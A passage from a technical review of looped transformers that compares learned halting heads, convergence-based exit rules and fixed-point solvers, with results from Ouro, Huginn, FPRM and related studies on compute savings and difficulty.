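Only part of this lead came from allocating iterations well among tokens. When Wu and colleagues kept the chosen numbers of iterations but assigned them to tokens at random, the smallest model lost 0.008 bits per byte, or two-fifths of its lead. The rest came from the model's better performance at shallow depths in general, much of which was due to the comparison model having rarely trained with three iterations or fewer. Against a version trained with an average of four iterations, the lead shrank to 0.006 bits per byte. The models with heads at best tied with a model trained to run exactly three iterations.

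The heads also gave some iterations to tokens that benefited little from them. In the 370-million-parameter model, the fifth of tokens with the highest final loss got the most iterations, 3.2 on average. Extra iterations lowered the loss about three times as much for the middle fifth as for these tokens.

Even a perfect halting head could not have gained much here, because a small model trained with three iterations was only 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained with eight. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that, before training a head, researchers run a model without one at several fixed depths and measure how much worse it does at the shallow ones. A head can improve on a shallow fixed depth by at most that loss plus any advantage of training at the full depth.

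### Waiting for the slowest token

A server usually generates many texts at once and processes their current tokens together in one pass, which has to continue until every token has halted. If each token had an independent 10% chance of needing all eight iterations, about 97% of passes over 32 tokens would run all eight.

In the 370-million-parameter model with the improved training, tokens stopped after 2.8 iterations on average, but a pass over 32 texts ran for 4.4. The model generated text about 1.6 times as fast as with eight iterations, but would have been about 2.3 times as fast if every token had run for 2.8. The comparison model also predicts better at 4.4 iterations than at 2.8, so the 370-million-parameter model's lead over it fell from about 0.02 bits per byte to 0.001, which is within the noise. Only the 770-million-parameter model kept a clear lead, at 0.003 bits per byte.

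Waiting wastes even more time when the model processes a prompt, because all the prompt's tokens go through each pass together. With a 2,048-token prompt, the exit rule made the 370-million-parameter model 1.18 times as fast, while a fixed depth equal to the average made it 1.96 times as fast.

The layers outside the repeated block limit the saving further. If a fraction f of the full computation takes place inside the block, running t of eight iterations costs

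(1 − f) + f × t/8

of the full amount. For this model f is about 0.79 during generation, so three iterations cost 51%. That makes the model about twice as fast, although the iteration count alone would suggest 2.7 times.

Software can avoid some of the waiting. Wu and colleagues tried regrouping the unfinished tokens into a smaller batch before each iteration, but this slowed generation because an iteration takes about as long for a few tokens as for 32. A more promising method replaces a stopped token with one from another text, which works because every iteration uses the same weights. Wu and colleagues did not test this method, but they cite Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis, who used it to remove the wait in Ouro and Huginn. The saving still cannot exceed what the realized steps allow.

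### What stopped tokens leave behind

Generating one text at a time also avoids the wait, but it leaves a gap: a stopped token has no keys and values for later tokens to attend to at the iterations it skipped. (In a batch, stopped tokens can keep computing until the pass ends, so the gap is smaller.)

In the 370-million-parameter model, leaving these entries out turned a lead of 0.022 bits per byte into a deficit of 0.035. Reusing the token's last computed keys and values at the skipped iterations, as Geiping and colleagues do in Huginn, restored almost all of the lead and took no measurable extra time. It is unclear why this works, since the keys and values that the token would have computed differ from the reused ones by 13 to 26%. Computing the missing entries from the state where the token stopped did worse than leaving them out.

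Wu and colleagues ask authors to report three numbers: the expected halting steps, the realized steps under a stated exit rule, and the iterations a batched pass runs. Authors should also give the threshold and batch size, and explain how the model fills in missing keys and values. The table gives the three numbers for Ouro and for two of Wu and colleagues' own models.

| Model | Maximum iterations | Stops at | Expected | Realized | Pass over 32 tokens |
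|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M, averaged states | 8 | 90% | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 370M, every iteration scored, strong prior | 8 | 30% | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 50% | 3.4 | 3.55 | 3.96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 5% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Tokens can also run for fewer steps than the expected number, because a low threshold stops them before they reach that average. The expected number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the model uses.

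### The head shapes the states it reads

A head trained with PonderNet's loss determines both when the network stops and how much weight each iteration gets in training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* separates these two functions. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò trained small looped networks on arithmetic modulo 23, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 22. Each problem had up to ten operations, and the networks could apply their block of four layers up to six times.

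The researchers trained some networks jointly with a head, either a single linear layer or a larger two-layer network. Other networks had no head, and the researchers fixed the weight of each iteration in the loss. One set of weights was uniform, and another favored early iterations, with 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17% on the six iterations. After training, the networks without heads stopped once the gap between their top two scores passed a threshold chosen on separate problems.

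| Training | Average iterations for 95% accuracy | Average iterations for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| fixed weights, uniform | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| linear head, uniform prior | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| larger head, uniform prior | 4.3 | never reached |
| fixed weights, favoring early iterations | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| linear head, same weights as prior | 2.8 | never reached |
| larger head, same weights as prior | 3.6 | never reached |

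The networks with heads did worse even though the researchers picked the best prior weight for each type of head. To find out whether the heads stopped at the wrong time or the states were poor, they froze trained networks and fitted new heads, which could learn when to stop but could not change the states. New heads came close to the final accuracy with far fewer iterations on a network trained with fixed weights, but they did no better than the original head on a network that had trained jointly with one.

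The states were therefore the main problem. In a representative pair of networks, the one trained with fixed weights answered every test problem correctly after six iterations, while the one trained with a head got only 76% right, a gap that a better exit rule could hardly close.

This result helps explain why Wu and colleagues needed a strong prior, which keeps the head's probabilities, and so the loss weights, closer to fixed values. But if the prior is too strong, the head no longer adapts the number of iterations to each token. At β = 1, their smallest model ran almost every token for the same number of iterations. Training the model with fixed loss weights and adding a head afterwards avoids this trade-off. Ouro's second stage trains the head on a frozen model, but the head had already weighted the loss when that model was trained in the first stage.

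### Heads that collapse

In the extreme case, a head stops every token at the same iteration, as Ouro's did without its entropy term. ACT can collapse to either the first or the last iteration, depending on the weight of the ponder cost. Wu and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models with seven weights. At 0.0001 and 0.003, nearly every token ran for all eight iterations. At 0.1 and above, every token stopped after the first iteration under any threshold from 50% to 95%. The number of iterations varied substantially between tokens only at 0.01 and 0.03. Even at those weights, the comparison model did as well or better once the exit rule had saved about one and a half iterations.

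In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) saw similar behavior with a PonderNet-style head, which often settled on a nearly fixed number of iterations. The outcome depended on the order of the training data. They suggest that the same kind of feedback loop causes this, starting from whichever iterations the early batches happen to favor.

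The head was also trained by reinforcement learning. It still outputs the same kind of stopping distribution, but the program samples one iteration from it for each example and scores only the prediction made there. If the loss is below the recent average, the program makes that iteration more likely; otherwise, it makes it less likely. A small entropy bonus keeps the choices varied.

The main task was to add two binary numbers. The model was trained on numbers with fewer than 20 digits, using at most 20 iterations, and tested on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

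| How training set the iterations | Accuracy on longer numbers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| always 20 | 34.2% | 7.4 points |
| random, within 5 of 20 | 34.2% | 4.7 points |
| PonderNet-style head | 29.4% | 15.1 points |
| reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 2.7 points |

These accuracies use the best iteration for each problem, chosen with the answer known, so they measure what the network can compute, not whether it stops at the right time. When the network trained by reinforcement learning chose its own iteration, its accuracy was 39.2%, still higher than the 29.6% for networks trained at random depths near the number of digits and stopped at exactly that number.

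It is less clear why reinforcement learning helped. An iteration with a 30% chance of being drawn supplies about 30% of the updates, so on average each iteration has the same weight as in PonderNet's loss. The feedback loop can therefore occur with either method. Without the entropy bonus, the new rule also collapsed, to a small number of iterations, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The advantage may come from sampling noise or from the different way of updating the head.

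The learned rule was best on two other tasks, one of them on nested brackets, but on copying a sequence it got 41.3% right, compared with 54.4% for random depths near the length of the sequence. Its copying results varied little between runs, so training reliably produced a worse method. Kuo and colleagues do not present the rule as a way to save computation. Training always runs all 20 iterations, and in use the network picks the most probable of 30 iterations, which can mean running past the one it picks.

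### Where a trained head wins

The best evidence for a trained head comes from Ouro. Zhu and colleagues found that their head beat a fixed number of iterations on MMLU. Wu and colleagues found that it is also good at telling tokens apart. They set the threshold to 5% so that Ouro-2.6B often stopped early, grouped tokens by the iteration at which they stopped, and measured the loss each group would have had at every iteration.

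| Stopped at | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 | Loss after 2 | Loss after 3 | Loss after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In the second and third rows, the loss falls steeply up to the iteration the head selected and barely changes afterwards. The head's probabilities are thus informative at a low threshold, even though Olszowiec and colleagues found that its halting probability passes 50% several iterations after the answer is decided. Assigning two or three iterations to tokens at random, with the same average of 2.4, would have raised the loss by 0.30 bits per byte.

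That is far more than the 0.008 gained by choosing between tokens in Wu and colleagues' own small model. Stopping too soon hurts Ouro more. Its loss rises from 1.25 to 1.76 bits per byte when every token runs for two iterations instead of four, so it matters a great deal which tokens continue. The comparison somewhat favors the head, because the baseline is Ouro stopped early rather than a model trained for two or three iterations.

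Batching still removes most of the gain. Compared with Ouro run at the fixed depth that a batched pass would need, the head was only 0.012 bits per byte better with 32 tokens in a pass, and 0.016 worse with 2,048. At a 50% threshold, which barely changed the loss, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of their iterations, but a 32-token pass skipped only about 1%.

The saving also depends on which measure of performance has to be preserved. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Schwethelm and colleagues that Ouro-1.4B keeps its accuracy on GSM8K down to about 2.5 iterations, a larger saving than would be possible if its loss on ordinary text had to stay the same. But *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* found that a fixed two iterations were enough for this model on such problems, so the saving may not be due to the head.

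Simple rules come close to Ouro's halting head on multiple-choice tests. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compared the head with rules based on the model's confidence or on changes in its state, using two sizes of Ouro and six benchmarks. The researchers used separate questions to pick the best simple rule for each of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The simple rule was more accurate and used fewer iterations in three cases. The head did better on both measures in two, with Ouro-1.4B on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. On ARC-Challenge, the head scored 59.8% with 2.65 iterations, while the simple rule scored 59.5% with 3.12. In most of the remaining cases, one method was more accurate and the other used fewer iterations. Many of the differences were small and came from single runs.

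The researchers estimated that the head, by running fewer iterations, made Ouro-1.4B 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four benchmarks, with accuracy 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with all four iterations.

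## Can a model stop when its state or output stops changing?

A convergence test is an exit rule that needs no trained halting head. After each iteration, the program compares the new state or output with the previous one and stops once the difference falls below a threshold τ. The test assumes that a computation is almost finished when it has almost stopped changing.

There are three common measures of change. Let z(t) be the latent state after iteration t, d(t) = z(t) − z(t−1) its latest change, and p(t) the output probabilities.

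| Test | Stops when |
|---|---|
| state test | size of d(t) < τ |
| output test | KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) < τ |
| acceleration test | size of d(t) − d(t−1) < τ |

The state test takes little compute, but it depends on scale because states with larger values also change by larger amounts. Many versions therefore divide the change by the size of the state. The output test is unaffected by state changes that don't alter the prediction, but it requires computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary after each iteration. Geiping and colleagues applied it to each token separately in Huginn, with a threshold of τ = 0.0005. Although Huginn was not trained to decide when to stop, using the test barely changed its score on a conversation benchmark, from 5.63 to 5.56.

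When a single stopping decision covers many positions, the average change can hide a few positions that are still changing. *LoopFit* (2026), which adds iteration to pretrained image generators, measures the relative change in each image patch and averages only the largest tenth of these changes. If one patch in 100 changes by 50% and the rest don't change, the ordinary average is 0.5%, while the average of the largest tenth is 5%.

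### A small change can leave a long way to go

The linear map z(t+1) = a z(t) + x shows how misleading a small change can be. With a between 0 and 1, each iteration covers a fraction 1 − a of the distance to the fixed point. The distance just before the latest change was therefore

distance = size of latest change / (1 − a)

Suppose each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by a. If a = 0.5, the distance remaining after a step equals the change the step made. If a = 0.99, the remaining distance is 99 times the change, so a threshold of 0.01 on the change would stop the model about one unit from its fixed point. Slow components like this occur in real networks, and one is enough to make the model stop too early.

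The output test can stop too early for the same reason. When probabilities change only slightly, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so it becomes tiny while the probabilities are still moving noticeably. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the probability of the second rises from 40% by 1.5 percentage points per iteration. The first rise gives a divergence of about 0.00047, so a test with τ = 0.0005 would stop there, even though the second answer would have become the more likely one six iterations later.

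The state can also slow down where there is no fixed point, as in the narrow passage in Kim's toy networks. With the constants in Kim's formula set to 1 and ε = 0.0001, a state test with τ = 0.001 would stop the network about 280 iterations before it gets through the passage.

Orbits cause the opposite error, because a state test never stops a model if each step moves its state by more than the threshold. An output test can stop an orbiting model if the decoded answer stays the same, but not if the answer keeps changing, as it can in the parity network of Kaissis and colleagues.

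### Measuring the change in the change

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà proposed the acceleration test because they were concerned that a state test could stop the model when the state's steps are small but still changing direction. Their test subtracts the previous change in the state from the latest one and stops the model only when the result is small twice in a row, so that a single small result that occurs by chance does not stop it.

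In a comparison of the three tests on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2, raising τ from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token with the acceleration test from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no change in prediction loss. The output test also preserved quality but was slower, because it had to decode every state. With the state test, predictions began to worsen above τ = 0.001 and were much worse at 0.01.

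The geometry suggests a simpler explanation for part of this advantage. If a state keeps moving at the same speed and turns by an angle θ at each iteration, then

size of the change in the change = 2 sin(θ/2) × size of the change

The trained model's direction of movement turned by roughly 50 to 60 degrees between iterations, so for movements of constant length the acceleration was 84 to 100% of the change. If each movement is instead half as long as the one before, a 60-degree turn makes the acceleration 1.7 times the latest change. In that case, the acceleration test is stricter than the state test at the same threshold, even without the requirement of two small values in a row. Comparing the tests at the same average number of iterations would show how much of the benefit comes from measuring acceleration.

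On slow motion in a straight line, the acceleration test is worse than the state test. In the linear map, the change in the change is 1 − a times the previous change, so

distance = size of the change in the change / (1 − a)²

where the distance is the one before the earlier of the two changes. At a = 0.99, it is 10,000 times the quantity that the test measures. With a = 1, the state drifts by the same amount at every iteration, the acceleration is exactly zero, and the test stops the model as soon as it has enough changes to compare. It therefore cannot distinguish a steady drift from a state at rest.

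### Stopping each token in a small language model

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, examined whether an output test can distribute iterations well among tokens. The model has 57 million parameters and Huginn's general layout, and it was trained with a random number of iterations, averaging eight. Its loss fell until the eighth iteration and then stayed level up to the 32nd.

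Logan counted a token as still moving if the KL divergence between its successive outputs was above 0.001. By this measure, 96% of tokens were moving at iteration 4, 73% at iteration 6, 33% at iteration 7 and 10% at iteration 8. Logan says the median token converges at about iteration 6, but it is closer to 7 based on these figures.

Logan then compared three methods at the same average number of iterations: running every token equally long, stopping each token by the output test, and using a trained router. The router is a linear layer that predicts from the state whether the token's top choice will still change. Its training labels came from running the same model to a greater depth. The table shows how far each method's prediction loss was above 3.189, the loss when every token ran for eight iterations.

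| Average iterations | Same number for every token | Output test | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

Logan reports that the output test matched full quality at an average of 4.94 iterations, a saving of 38%, while the router needed 7.99 and saved almost nothing. The match is close but not exact, since in the table the output test's loss at five iterations is still 0.003 above the full-depth loss. Most of the saving doesn't require a test, because running every token for five iterations raises the loss by only 0.010. The test helps most clearly at an average of three iterations, where it lowers the loss by 0.041 compared with running every token for three.

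The output test saved iterations by stopping tokens whose remaining changes hardly affected the loss, rather than waiting for convergence. Most tokens were still changing at iteration 6 by the 0.001 criterion, so an average of 4.94 iterations requires a looser threshold.

The router's poor result is weak evidence about trained rules in general. The router used only the current state, whereas the output test compared two successive outputs. The router also learned to predict when the top choice would become final, but the comparison scored the whole distribution. Olszowiec and colleagues found that much of the change in the output can come after that point. A router trained to predict improvements in loss, as Ouro's head is in its second stage, would have been a stronger trained rule to compare with the output test.

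The larger model comes from a single training run. Logan measured no speedup, because the test program ran every token to the maximum depth and ignored the iterations after a token had stopped. Running all tokens for five iterations instead of eight made the model about 1.5 times as fast, which is roughly the most that early stopping could achieve in this test with perfect batching. The experiment also used existing text, so it did not test what happens when generated tokens leave gaps in the stored keys and values. However, Yu and colleagues generated substantially more text per second by stopping looped language models when their states barely changed.

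### A network designed to settle

Logan added a convergence test to a finished model. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built convergence into their puzzle network, FPRM. FPRM has no halting head, and the program applies the same convergence test in training and in use.

FPRM normalizes only the input to each part of a layer, because the researchers found that normalizing the running state made very deep networks hard to train. To prevent the state from growing without limit, they scale it down in two places. Each attention or feed-forward part f updates the state as

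z ← α₁ z + β₁ f(normalized z)

and before the next iteration the network mixes in the puzzle x:

z ← α₂ z + β₂ x

For the Sudoku network, α₁ starts at 0.75 and α₂ at 0.25, and training can change both. The researchers prove that the state stays bounded for suitable values of α and β, and they give a condition under which it converges. If the layers together multiply the distance between two states by at most λ, a full iteration multiplies it by at most α₂λ. By Banach's theorem, the state converges if α₂λ is below 1. With α₂ = 0.25, this condition is met when λ is below 4. Training does not enforce this limit, and some puzzles make the network oscillate.

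The program therefore reduces the size of each update:

z(t+1) = η f(z(t)) + (1 − η) z(t)

Here f is one full iteration and η is between 0 and 1. This damping leaves the fixed points where they are, since f(z) = z gives z(t+1) = z for any η, but it replaces each eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian with 1 + η(λ − 1). For example, if λ = −1.5, the undamped state oscillates away from the fixed point. Setting η = 0.5 changes the eigenvalue to −0.25, and the state converges quickly. Damping can stabilize any fixed point whose eigenvalues all have real parts below 1, but it does not help with drift, where λ = 1, and it makes slow convergence in a straight line even slower.

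FPRM stops when the largest difference between corresponding numbers in z and f(z) is less than 10% of the largest number in f(z). The program compares z with the undamped f(z), so shrinking η does not by itself make the state look settled. If this relative difference goes a set number of iterations without reaching a new low, the program multiplies η by a constant just below 1. The run also ends when η becomes too small or the iterations reach a limit, so the network can stop without settling.

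A 10% threshold is loose. If the slowest part of the state covers a tenth of its remaining distance per iteration, the state could pass the test while its distance from the fixed point is as large as its own norm. But Movahedi and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference as long as it was reasonably small, and that accuracy stopped improving at about the depth where the relative change levelled off.

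FPRM's best Sudoku result was 94.2%, compared with a published 74.7% for a version of TRM of similar size. Results varied between training runs, however. With a faster reduction of η, three FPRM runs averaged 80.6% and three TRM runs averaged 66.9%. FPRM was more accurate in these runs, but it used a median of about 400 to 700 iterations, depending on the run, compared with a fixed 336 for TRM. On some of the hardest puzzles, FPRM had not met its stopping rule after 10,000 layer passes.

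The convergence test had a clearer advantage on a task that requires combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements and tested on sequences of 128. FPRM got 98.1% right with an average of 120 iterations. TRM, with an added convolution layer that suits the task, got 91.4% right with a fixed 320 iterations, but only 65.3% when its halting head controlled when it stopped. On a second version of the task, the head preserved accuracy much better, at 96.2%, but used far more computation than FPRM. A head trained on short sequences can stop at the wrong time on longer ones, whereas a convergence test checks whether the current run has stopped changing. The networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the exit rule.

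Damping worked best when the model was also trained with it. Sudoku accuracy averaged 90.3% over three runs with damping both during and after training, 87.2% without damping, and 83.8% with damping added only after training. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they are consistent with Park and Rusch's finding that removing oscillation too early can spoil an answer.

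### Solving for the fixed point directly

A program can calculate the fixed point instead of waiting for repeated updates to settle. Suppose the one-number map has a = 0.99 and x = 1. Starting from 0, the first two changes are 1 and 0.99. Their ratio gives a = 0.99, and the distance formula then gives the exact fixed point, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Ordinary iteration would need hundreds of steps to get close.

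Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, use a many-dimensional version of this idea, called Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to estimate the fixed point. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y(0) for each token, and a module T of one or two layers refines it. The solver looks for a vector y* with

y* = T(y* + y(0))

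It stops when one application of T would change the vector by less than about 0.02 to 0.03% of its size, or when it reaches a limit of 32 or 64 iterations, depending on the model.

A solver can find a fixed point that iteration would never reach. With a = 1.1, the first two changes from 0 are 1 and 1.1. The same calculation gives a fixed point of −10, but repeated updates move the state steadily away from it. Meeting the solver's tolerance therefore does not show that the fixed point is stable. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad prove convergence only by assuming that T contracts distances near the solution, which they say was generally true in their experiments but is not guaranteed. Movahedi and colleagues also tried Anderson acceleration in early versions of FPRM and found that it made convergence harder.

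The module needed the proposal at every iteration for most tokens to converge. In a 60-million-parameter version, 99.7% of tokens reached the tolerance when the module received the proposal every time, after 8.4 iterations on average. Only 12.4% did when it received the proposal just at the start. Starting the solver from zero instead of from the proposal reduced the share to 71.3%, even with the module still receiving the proposal at every iteration.

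Training made the solver almost unnecessary in the main language models. Models with 140 to 770 million parameters gave their best predictions after a single iteration, and the largest did about as well with none. The solution and the proposal are the same kind of vector, so training the model to predict well at the fixed point also moves the proposal towards that point. These models predicted text better than Parcae models of the same size, but their stopping times hardly varied, so a convergence test could save few iterations.

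The same method's results on puzzles are less certain. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that a network with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of the hard Sudokus, but Movahedi and colleagues reached only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce the result.

### The choice of threshold can decide the winner

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* found that simple exit rules can do about as well as Ouro's halting head on multiple-choice tests. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) examined whether such comparisons depend on how researchers choose the stopping thresholds. Pagadala preregistered the main study, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before looking at the test results. The study used an unmodified Ouro-1.4B with four iterations and one stopping decision per question.

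The study compared Ouro's head with a trained probe and several untrained rules, including an output test on the probabilities of the answer options. The probe is a small statistical model that estimates the chance that the current answer is final. Its inputs include the model's confidence and the head's cumulative halting probability. Pagadala chose the thresholds on 20,250 development questions and tested on 8,517 new ones, including 4,750 from the three main benchmarks.

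Each method was allowed to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four iterations. Under the simpler selection rule, a threshold qualified if its measured loss on the development questions was within this limit. Under the stricter rule, the upper end of an estimated 95% range for the loss also had to be within the limit. Pagadala then chose the qualifying threshold that saved the most iterations. The table shows the share of the four iterations saved on the test questions, averaged over the three main benchmarks.

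| Selection rule | Trained probe | Ouro's head | Probe minus head |
|---|---|---|---|
| measured loss within the limit | 33.7% | 35.9% | −2.2 points |
| upper estimate also within the limit | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 points |

Changing the selection rule therefore reversed which method was preferred. Both differences are well outside sampling error, with 95% confidence intervals of −2.6 to −1.8 and 4.9 to 5.7 points. The stricter comparison was the main preregistered test.

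With the simpler rule's thresholds, five of the six combinations of method and benchmark exceeded the one-point limit on new questions. The head's loss on one benchmark rose from 0.98 points in development to 1.57 in the test. This is a predictable risk when a researcher tries many thresholds and keeps the one that saves the most, because some will look safe by chance. *LoopFit* chooses its threshold in a similar way, allowing one fewer solved puzzle out of 96. Under the stricter rule, all the measured losses stayed within the limit. The probe saved more than the head but also lost more accuracy, an average of 0.39 points compared with 0.08.

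The untrained output test saved 23.8%, and the difference from the probe was only 0.1 points (confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7). The study therefore did not show that training the probe helps, but it also did not prove that the two methods are equivalent. Pagadala decided to emphasise this comparison after seeing the results. In an earlier estimate on development data, the probe had saved 25.8% and the output test only 20.7%.

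How change was measured mattered more than whether the rule was trained. Testing how much the latent state changed saved only 14.9%, and rules based on the model's confidence or uncertainty saved 17 to 18%. Ouro's state keeps drifting, so an output test can be useful even in a model whose state has no fixed point.

A KL threshold that works for one kind of question may be much too loose or too strict for another. Pagadala's procedure chose thresholds of 0.0035, 0.037 and 0.00027 for the three benchmarks, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. These apply to the probabilities of a few answer options, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.0005 that Geiping and colleagues used for whole vocabularies.

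Two further benchmarks tested how well the methods transferred to unfamiliar questions, using one threshold per method for all tasks. On Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, the probe stopped the model after two iterations on 1,785 of 1,930 questions. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 40.1%, more than three times the permitted loss. Ouro's head kept the loss within the limit but saved only 2.8%. Both methods stayed within the limit on the other benchmark. Pagadala does not report results for the output test on either benchmark, so we don't know whether that test would have transferred better than the probe.

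All these savings were calculated from stored runs of four iterations, not from measured time. In a check on 600 development questions, stopping the model early gave the same answers. Ouro's released software always computes all four iterations and then chooses which output to use, so its early exits do not yet save computation.

### When a convergence test can be trusted

A convergence test is best suited to a model whose states settle quickly and whose predictions are usable at many depths. Training at varied depths helps make predictions usable at more of them. Logan compared two small models trained on children's stories. The model always trained with four iterations had a loss of 1.97 at four iterations, 6.01 at one and 2.50 at sixteen. The model trained with varying numbers of iterations had a loss of about 1.88 from four to sixteen. Stopping the fixed-depth model a little early or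 late could therefore make its predictions noticeably worse, even if its output had almost stopped changing.

A program can partly guard against slow convergence by estimating a from the ratio of successive changes and then applying the distance formula. This works well only once the slowest part of the state dominates the movement. Suppose the distance to the fixed point after t iterations is 0.5^t + 0.1 × 0.99^t. After seven iterations, the ratio of the last two changes is 0.53, which gives an estimated remaining distance of about 0.01. The true distance is 0.10. The estimate is too low because the fast part still accounts for most of the movement.

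A more reliable check is to run the model on a sample of problems far past the point where the test would stop it, and count how many answers change. The sample should come from the same kind of task and include hard problems, since the model's output is most likely to pause on these before a late correction. The threshold should also include a safety margin and be confirmed on new questions.

Passing such a check is evidence that more iterations would not have changed the answer, but not that the answer is right, because the check does not distinguish false fixed points from true ones.

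## Does the number of iterations track how hard a problem is?

Researchers often say a looped model adapts to difficulty when it runs for more iterations on some inputs than on others. Whether this is accurate depends on how they define difficulty and how they count iterations. They may count until the answer stops changing, until the latent state settles, or until an exit rule stops the model.

### Four meanings of difficulty

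A problem may be called hard because it needs many steps that depend on one another, because people find it difficult, because models often answer it wrongly, or because it is unlike the training data. One kind of difficulty does not imply the others. Adding up fifty numbers takes many steps, but most people can do it. Naming the capital of a little-known province takes one step for someone who has learned it, and thinking for longer won't help anyone who hasn't. A simple sum in an unfamiliar notation is easy once someone explains the notation.

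The number of dependent steps in a problem is the only kind of difficulty with an obvious connection to the number of iterations, because each iteration can use the results of the one before. The other kinds should matter only where they add dependent steps or make the latent state converge more slowly.

### Problems with a known number of steps

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B to choose among listed options without generating text. They froze Ouro's weights, added small trainable adapters, and trained the model to answer after each of eight iterations, twice as many as Ouro was originally trained with. The answer comes from the last token of the prompt, so each problem has a single decision iteration.

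For two tasks, Gan and colleagues generated problems with an exact number of steps. In a liar chain, each person says that another tells the truth or lies, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. In object swaps, five people trade objects in pairs, and the model must say who ends up with a particular object. The training problems had up to 8 steps and the test problems up to 16. They also recorded where Ouro's original halting head would stop the model at a 50% threshold.

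| Task and measure | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar chains: decision iteration | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Liar chains: head stops at | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Liar chains: accuracy (chance 50%) | 99.7% | 100% | 90.6% | 60.3% |
| Object swaps: decision iteration | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Object swaps: head stops at | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Object swaps: accuracy (chance 20%) | 99.4% | 88.6% | 75.3% | 50.8% |

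Both measures rise with the number of steps. The model is right more than 90% of the time on liar chains of up to eight steps, so wrong answers cannot explain much of the increase over that range. At 16 steps it does little better than chance, so a late decision may reflect switching between answers as much as useful computation.

When there are only two possible answers, the decision iteration understates how many iterations the model needs. Suppose the model takes four iterations to work out a chain and answers "yes" until then. If "yes" is right for half the chains, those answers never change and count as decided at iteration 1, while the rest count as decided at iteration 4. The average is then 2.5, even though every chain took four iterations. The data fit this account, since on liar chains of six or more steps the first and last answers differ about half the time.

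A better guide is the longest chain the model can handle after a given number of iterations. Gan and colleagues counted a chain length as within the limit if accuracy was at least 75% at that length and every shorter one. The limit was 3 steps after one iteration, 6 after two and 11 after four, and it did not rise with further iterations, up to 16. One pass through Ouro's 24 layers therefore covers about three steps. Other models will have other rates, because the training budget largely determines how fast small networks work through a sequence.

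*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained small looped models on chains of facts about invented entities. To answer a question, a model had to look up one fact, use the result to look up the next, and so on. An output test based only on the KL divergence often stopped the model too early. When the test also required low entropy, meaning that the model was confident, the average number of iterations followed the number of lookups more closely.

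The stopping rule itself may produce part of that relation. The model's lead for the right answer peaked lower on longer chains, so a rule that stops only once the model is confident will tend to run longer on them whether or not the extra iterations help. The same concern applies to *AdaLoop* (2026), which stops three vision-language models when their answers are stable. The average stopping point rose with labelled difficulty in all three, but any such rule runs longer wherever answers change more often. In *AdaLoop*'s favor, adaptive stopping also improved accuracy in most difficulty groups.

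Several other models show the same trend:

- *SwiftLoop* (2026) examined LOTUS-3B, a looped model that works on mathematics problems in latent vectors, on 1,648 problems from GSM8K. Problems with fewer steps in their reference solutions tended to need fewer of its six iterations. This measures when the model first has enough computation to be right, which an exit rule cannot know.
- *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) trained models on synthetic tasks of adjustable size. They ran longer on larger instances, although training never labelled any instance as hard.
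- *Looped Actor* (2026) trained a looped network to play Boxoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. In games it won, the average rose from 6 iterations with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining.

Movahedi and colleagues measured the difficulty of Sudokus by the number of empty cells, which only roughly tracks the number of steps needed, since a puzzle with few empty cells can still need a long deduction. The state of their network, FPRM, settled much more slowly on puzzles with more empty cells, so it ran for longer before meeting the convergence test. They left the hardest puzzles out of one comparison with TRM because FPRM did not stop on them within the limit on layer passes. Average stopping times exclude such unfinished runs, so they understate how much slower the hardest puzzles are.

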